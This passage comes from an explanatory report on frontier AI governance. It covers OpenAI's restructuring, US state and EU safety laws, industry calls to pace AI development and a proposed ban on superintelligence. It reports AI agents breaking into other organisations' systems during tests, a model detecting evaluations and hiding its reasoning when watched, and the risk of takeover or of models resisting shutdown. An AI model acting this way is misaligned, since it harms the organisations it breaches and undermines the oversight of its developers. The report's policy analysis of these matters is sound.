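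The promise to stop and assist is also missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where, according to the organisers, it would have to appear to bind the company legally. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors had at least tried to assert their authority in 2023.

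### The verdict on Musk's claims

A nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after a three-week trial. The jurors found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict, which Musk called a "calendar technicality".

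Musk wants to appeal but may have to wait, because other parts of the case are still open. By mid-August the judge had not granted the separate final judgment that would let him appeal at once, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The remaining claims are mostly about competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft unfairly shut out rivals such as xAI. OpenAI also has counterclaims. In July the judge sent both sides to a retired federal judge for mediation, NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported. Even if Musk won all his remaining claims, the judge would not have ruled on whether a charity may hand its work to a business.

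### Would a different owner build safer AI?

The campaign against conversion relied on the premise that a developer with the right owner and duties would build safer AI. OpenAI's history is only a rough test of this, because nobody can observe the same company under a different owner.

The behaviour of investors is some evidence that nonprofit oversight can restrain OpenAI. The company defended its revised plan to California Attorney General Rob Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a critical reading of that defence, reports that the company conceded that nonprofit oversight had deterred investors. Investors would have little reason to object to oversight that had no effect. But they may have objected more to the profit caps, since OpenAI completed the deal after dropping the caps, while the nonprofit kept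 its powers over safety.

The strongest evidence against the premise that nonprofit control restrains OpenAI comes from opponents of the conversion. Not for Private Gain argues that OpenAI was no safer than its competitors, complaining that it rushed safety tests to meet a release date, broke a promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to a safety team, and imposed harsh non-disparagement agreements on departing staff. All of this happened while the nonprofit had full legal control. Not for Private Gain admits that the safeguards had not kept management from trying to remove them, so it also asks for a stronger board. A defender of the old structure can reply that OpenAI would have behaved worse without it, though nobody can test that claim.

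The new structure was probably already in force when executives reportedly rejected the two employees' warning about monitoring, before the Hugging Face breach. The mission-only rule binds directors, who may never hear about such a decision. The safety committee can review how OpenAI develops its models, but the strongest measure the California memorandum names is halting a release, which would do little about a model that escapes during a test. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, though a company with any structure might have done the same after such an incident.

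Good governance at one company also doesn't remove the competition. The signatories accepted that OpenAI's structure had drawbacks by design. If those drawbacks slow a careful developer down, a careless one may reach AGI first. The signatories replied that OpenAI could then give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. This is consistent with the charter, but it only helps if the recipient can be trusted with them.

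On this evidence, ownership rules can make caution lawful and give officials a way to intervene, but they do not ensure that anyone will be cautious. In a note to their letter, the signatories said they did not consider it impossible in principle for a commercial company to build AGI responsibly. They complained that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from the promise.

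### If no owner could control it

For someone who thinks superintelligence can never be controlled, the dispute is largely irrelevant, because neither a charity's directors nor shareholders could switch off an uncontrollable machine. The 20 concessions affect who gives orders to OpenAI, but not whether its most advanced system would obey them.

Ownership could still matter before anyone builds such a machine, because a charity is freer than a business to decide against building it. The signatories stressed that OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, which is not the same as building it. A director who became convinced that AGI was uncontrollable could argue that the mission required OpenAI to stop. Under the 2025 rules, the company's directors could not reject that argument on the grounds that stopping would cost shareholders money.

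The charter doesn't provide for this case, however. Its promise to stop applies when another trustworthy project is close to AGI, and OpenAI would then help that project finish. If OpenAI gave up, its rivals would carry on, as Altman assumed in 2015. Someone who accepts the impossibility diagnosis would therefore still need a ban that covered every developer.

People who want such a ban can still care who owns OpenAI in the meantime. Kokotajlo and Russell both signed the letter to the attorneys general and, six months later, the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

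## Frontier AI safety laws in the United States and the European Union

The concessions that the two attorneys general obtained bind only OpenAI, but a law can bind its rivals too. Since 2024, several American state legislatures have passed bills to regulate the companies that train the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the most ambitious one, California's SB 1047, in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted milder laws. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than any of those states has.

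### What SB 1047 would have required

Fortune (2024) reported that State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have been the first in the United States to make companies that build large models test them for safety. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight also counted if they did as much harm.

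The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave developers duties at each stage:

- Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
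- Every year from 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which matters for companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights. The requirement also assumed that a model would neither resist being switched off nor copy itself elsewhere first. Yampolskiy doubts that this assumption holds for a superintelligence, though it is reasonable for an ordinary program.

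The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court could also award damages or order the company to stop. Officials would have needed such a court order to keep a model off the market.

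### What counts as reasonable care

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an early draft of the bill, noted that California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 would have let the state enforce a similar standard before anyone was hurt. To decide whether a developer had been careful enough, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

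Reasonable care doesn't guarantee safety. A surgeon can take every sensible precaution and still lose a patient. The standard works where precautions substantially reduce the risk and people can accept what remains. SB 1047 required developers to write a protocol that would satisfy their duty of care if they carried it out, which presupposes that advanced AI meets both conditions. The bill therefore rests on a competence diagnosis, mainly the kind that places the fault in the market. On that diagnosis, companies save time and money by being careless, so the state should make carelessness expensive.

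If no protocol could make the risk acceptable, the bill would in theory have banned all developers from releasing models. But developers would have judged their own protocols first, and the Attorney General would have had to convince a court that the whole industry was wrong. The comparison with other developers would have made this harder, because no company would have stood out if all were equally reckless. However, the court could have given the comparison little weight, and the annual statement would have had to assess the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient".

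The ban on unreasonably risky models also exempted training and reasonable evaluation. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the ban might not have applied, but the developer's general duty to take care would have.

### The dispute and the veto

In a press release from the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly and called the veto a dangerous gamble. If he is right about the speed, legislators can't rely on learning from the first disaster, the way they did with many earlier technologies.

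According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, told lawmakers that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that startups use, "rely on standards that do not exist", and lead to different rules in different places. He had a point about standards, because researchers can't yet give quantified assurances of safety, so a court would have had little to measure a developer's care against. Someone who holds the present-methods diagnosis would agree with him about standards, but conclude that companies should not be training such models yet.

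The complaint about open-source models was partly right. Few startups could spend $100 million on a training run, so the bill would rarely have applied to them directly. But Meta would have had to take reasonable care over copies of its models that others had modified, and it might have stopped publishing its models as a result. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant to encourage this caution, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) noted that people had called the bill everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and attributed some of the disagreement to misreadings of the text.

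Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The bill would also impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

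The blogger Zvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers build unsafe systems, nobody will be able to enforce restrictions on the systems or on how people use them. Whether regulating use is enough depends on the danger. A model can treat job applicants unfairly only if an employer uses it to choose between them, so a rule about use makes sense there, but a model that escapes during testing has no user to regulate. Newsom's point about smaller models was a reason to cover more of them, which would have made the bill stricter.

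### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, so the size of the models can't have been his whole objection to the earlier bill. The bills differ more in what they require. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

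AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, relies on disclosure. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and respond to incidents. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see.

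The California legislature's stated reason for requiring safety frameworks in SB 53 was that the major developers already published them voluntarily, but not all gave consistent and sufficient information. This reason reflects the version of the competence diagnosis in which the problem is that outsiders know too little. SB 53 also makes voluntary promises enforceable, since the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty equals 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

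California's law does not set a minimum standard for the framework. A company can weaken a promise as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state cannot reject the change, though journalists and investors may object.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a model escaped but injured nobody and did limited damage, this would generally count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials could therefore miss many of the minor failures that would help them anticipate a major one.

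Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a first step that builds evidence for later regulation. This approach answers Newsom's demand for evidence but assumes there will be time to act on that evidence. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

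### New York adds a regulator and Illinois adds audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with rules like California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

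The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes further than California's law in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, can write regulations and require further disclosures. The office addresses the state's lack of expertise if a financial regulator can hire people who understand frontier models.

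New York also forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a safety licence, it cannot be refused by the office because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits rather than rely only on what companies report about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety procedures to demonstrating that they work as intended. The version that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) requires auditors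 to have technical expertise and gives them access to unredacted documents. It also bars auditors and companies from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. SB 1047's auditors would have had a harder question to answer, because they would also have checked whether the company had taken reasonable care.

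WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that Pritzker blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians who are "captive to special interests". He was faulting the government's motives more than its knowledge. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that she wanted safeguards before a "preventable catastrophe". Someone who accepted the impossibility diagnosis would say that only a ban could prevent such a catastrophe.

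### The European Commission can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires developers to reduce the risks as well as describe their approach to them.

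Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act therefore responds to all three complaints, about missing information, bad incentives and governments without expertise. Its main limit is that the power of withdrawal covers only the European market, so the Commission could not use it to end a training run in California or stop an American company from using a model internally.

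| Law and status in December 2026 | Applies to | Main duty | Maximum fine | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California: vetoed | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; annual audit | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | Yes, through a court order |
| SB 53, California: in force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
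| RAISE Act, New York: takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with faster reports and a new regulator | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| SB 315, Illinois: takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| AI Act, EU: Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report incidents | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market |

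Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the dates for Illinois. The state laws may not last in their current form. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. In November 2026, members of Congress were still negotiating how far a federal safety law should override state laws.

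### Too weak or too strict?

Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence will object that these laws treat an impossible task as a matter of good management. They would expect a superintelligence to remain uncontrollable even if developers fully complied, yet politicians might believe they had dealt with the danger. This critic would want a law that bans superintelligence outright, like the one Sanders and Casar have proposed.

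Defenders can reply that the state laws don't give anyone permission to build anything. Companies could already train these models, and without SB 53 they would do so with less scrutiny. Incident reports might also give a government the evidence that persuades it to impose a ban. But if MIRI is right that the hardest problems will appear only in far more capable systems, regulators could receive years of encouraging reports before a disaster and take them as proof that the law was working.

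People who consider AI manageable make the opposite complaint, that such laws burden a useful technology to prevent disasters that may never happen. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, which contained an open-ended duty of care. It is a weaker objection to the later state laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the state House unanimously. The companies' support suggests that the burden is tolerable, but also that the bill requires little they were unwilling to do.

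The Commission's power to withdraw a model imposes a heavier burden, since a mistaken withdrawal could deprive Europeans of a useful product and its developer of a large market. The Commission would need good evidence of danger before using this power, but Uuk and colleagues found that tests for loss of control do not yet reliably show how a model will behave in real use.

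## Developers and their employees ask for a slower pace

Employees of the companies that these laws regulate have asked for something the laws don't provide, a way to slow the whole industry down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to this, and that AI might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this research. The blogger Zvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

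The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who thought it was too early for a slowdown could also sign. Senior executives were among those who signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 names by early August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The employees who demanded a right to warn in 2024 had wanted protection from their employers. This time OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which had no immediate downside for them. In its endorsement, quoted by Zvi, OpenAI said it expected pacing to be needed "at some point in the future".

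The signatories mainly blame competition. They write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow them all down together. This is the competence diagnosis applied to the market and to governments.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They consider all three uncertain, but want governments to start with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

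### Breaches and pauses in the summer of 2026

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said he felt this breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its AI model, Claude, had got into three organisations' systems during the company's cybersecurity tests.

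OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links this pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

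Each company decided for itself when to resume. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) shows the risk of this in its account of Astra's release. Safety testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers reported that they could not judge the model's safety, but the company released it anyway.

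### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown to begin (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

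In 2023, Amodei thought a pause "made little sense". Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" of evidence about what goes wrong, and believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

This reverses the reasoning behind the 2023 letter, which was to stop before such models existed. Amodei's argument also depends on lessons from today's models applying to much more capable ones, and MIRI doubts that they will.

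He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

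Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The second step might require the US government to waive antitrust law, because competitors may break that law by agreeing to hold back their products. A company could therefore reasonably blame antitrust law for its failure to cooperate, but the law doesn't stop it from slowing down alone.

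For the third step, 24 часа's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* lists four levels of agreement that Amodei described. Countries could ban plainly dangerous uses, test models jointly before release, limit the speed of self-improvement, or slow or temporarily halt development in general, which would be the hardest. He thought a general slowdown or halt was unlikely in the near future because governments would struggle to detect cheating.

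Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but did not commit his company, xAI, to anything. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord includes several competitors, which a remedy for a race needs to do. But it is voluntary, and no authority can punish a company that ignores it, so a cautious signatory still has reason to fear the others.

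### Five principles for a law

By 30 November Amodei wanted binding rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

1. Risk assessment: companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Testing and auditing: independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
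3. Embedded evaluators: the access that Anthropic had promised voluntarily would become compulsory.
4. A speed limit: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a powerful new model to help build its successors.
5. Pacing: companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The first two would fill gaps in the state laws, which don't let officials stop a model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

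According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the newest idea, a speed limit, to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would prevent a runaway cycle of self-improvement and give people time to study each model. A government agency could extend that time.

If training a new model took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26. Training does take time, so the actual numbers would be lower, but a two-week wait may not change them much. The rule also doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and older models could keep working on new ones during the wait. The proposal, as quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, covers only models that are significantly more capable, so a developer might avoid the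 wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

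### When would Anthropic stop?

Amodei rejects the question of whether AI is too dangerous to build. He argues that the odds of disaster depend on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that people who ask the question treat those odds as fixed, like a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is an unusually pure competence diagnosis, because it makes the danger depend almost entirely on how well people build and govern AI.

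He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The first reason would disappear if every country stopped together, but the other two would not. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also complains that Amodei asserts Anthropic can build AI safely but doesn't explain why, or how the company would find out if it was wrong.

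That second complaint matters a great deal for the promise to stop, because Amodei names no test result, incident or level of risk that would change his mind. Anthropic itself would decide when to stop, and a company with a valuable business would face pressure to conclude that it could still manage the risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic had given up a firmer promise in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

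The old pledge would have required a pause if Anthropic found its safeguards inadequate for the next model, even if it believed better ones were possible. Amodei's promise would not require a pause in that case, because it takes effect only if the company concludes that safe AI cannot be achieved. Someone who holds the present-methods diagnosis would want the old pledge back. The delay to January shows that Anthropic can still choose to wait for better safeguards, but outsiders can no longer hold it to the pledge.

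OpenAI has a similar exception. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 the company changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Both companies made some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. This is what one would expect if competition is the problem, and it makes voluntary promises least reliable when competition is closest.

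### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Even if developers build "perfectly aligned AI", they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

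Yampolskiy and Aguirre rely on the same premise when they argue that people cannot control what they don't understand. Unlike Uuk and colleagues, Druzin and colleagues also treat an aligned but uncontrolled superintelligence as possible. OpenAI, which is trying to build superintelligence, accepts this possibility and so concedes that solving alignment might not be enough.

OpenAI says that a system "vastly" beyond people's understanding "may" escape their control, but it doesn't conclude that nobody should build one. The danger, on this account, depends on the size of the gap between people and machines. If that is right, people could stay in control by keeping the gap small and letting AI advance as they became better at overseeing it. OpenAI would raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques and human capabilities increased. If neither ever increased enough, the limits would stay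 in place and amount to a permanent ban on anything beyond them.

A supporter of Stop AI would answer that any superintelligence would already be too far beyond people. OpenAI offers no evidence that some superintelligent systems would be controllable, and its critics have no proof that all of them would be uncontrollable. The proposal to limit the gap between AI and people is still more cautious than relying on alignment alone, because the limit would protect people even if developers wrongly believed they had aligned a system.

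In practice, the gap is hard to measure. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its models' progress.

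InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its models. OpenAI admits that monitoring has become harder as models have improved, and the tests of Astra suggest that the requirement would be hard to meet if strictly enforced. The company does not specify who would enforce it or what governments would do. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

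OpenAI has suggested limits before. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability, and that an international authority could inspect the largest projects. But the company expected safety to come from learning how to build a safe superintelligence. In November 2025 it still wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". Now it says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over humanity's future. This position applies before deployment and after alignment succeeds.

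### What the companies gain

Amodei and Altman both want rules that would bind their competitors. Someone who sincerely blamed the market would ask for this, but a company trying to protect its position would too, so the demand alone doesn't reveal the motive. Actions the companies have taken to their own disadvantage are better evidence, but that evidence is mixed.

Anthropic delayed a model even though, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay came in the month of Anthropic's stock market debut, when its shares briefly fell below their initial price. But Anthropic also released two new frontier models that month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and its own waiting period is a fraction of the one it recommends for everybody.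 OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", yet it had released Astra that same month despite the testers' doubts. Google's DeepMind chair, Demis Hassabis, welcomed Amodei's first essay, and Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Musk endorsed pacing while xAI was spending heavily on more computing power.

Lobbying is another test of a developer's call for a slower pace. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X, in a post that Common Dreams reproduces, that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October 2026. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework.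 Bullock praised Amodei's essay but predicted that Anthropic would go on opposing strong laws, and said he would be glad to be wrong. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's response to a bill containing them would largely show whether Bullock is right.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, suspects that the established companies want to write the rules to keep others out. He says only they can afford the lawyers, and he notes that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. Compulsory audits would make it more expensive to enter the frontier market, but the proposed wait would most disadvantage the developer with the most capable new model and give slower rivals time to catch up.

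Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports a similar suspicion from China's government, that American executives are coordinating to stop China from catching up. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to keep advanced chips from it. He argues that democracies can safely slow down only if they have a large lead, but a rival has little reason to agree to a slowdown meant to preserve that lead.

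### Too much or too little

Some opponents reject any slowdown. Schneider, Lambert and Sun report in *ModelTalk* that Trump called the September campaign a conspiracy. They also discuss whether product liability could replace a slowdown, and the cancer cures that could be lost in an 18-month pause. The lost cures are a real objection to a long halt, but a weaker one to a wait of 60 to 90 days, during which doctors and scientists could still use the new model. Liability is limited because, as Ball conceded to Tegmark, no court can make a company pay for damage greater than the company is worth.

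Observer's columnist would slow the release of models but not their development, as regulators do with new medicines. That would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing and involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

Trump can also veto a law, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported Amodei's principles, 11 Republican senators would have to join them to override a veto.

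Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Their objection applies equally to OpenAI's thresholds. Zvi adds that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. He also says the embedded evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

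Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. In lectures introduced by Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Speaking for himself, he said the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. He has long thought alignment may be solvable, so he is alarmed by how little time is left and how unreliable current training methods are.

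Senator Bernie Sanders wants stricter limits than any of them: his and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence. Explaining the bill, he said that a driver speeding towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" and not just slow down, Common Dreams reports.

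## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI below that level until a new federal department was ready to supervise it.

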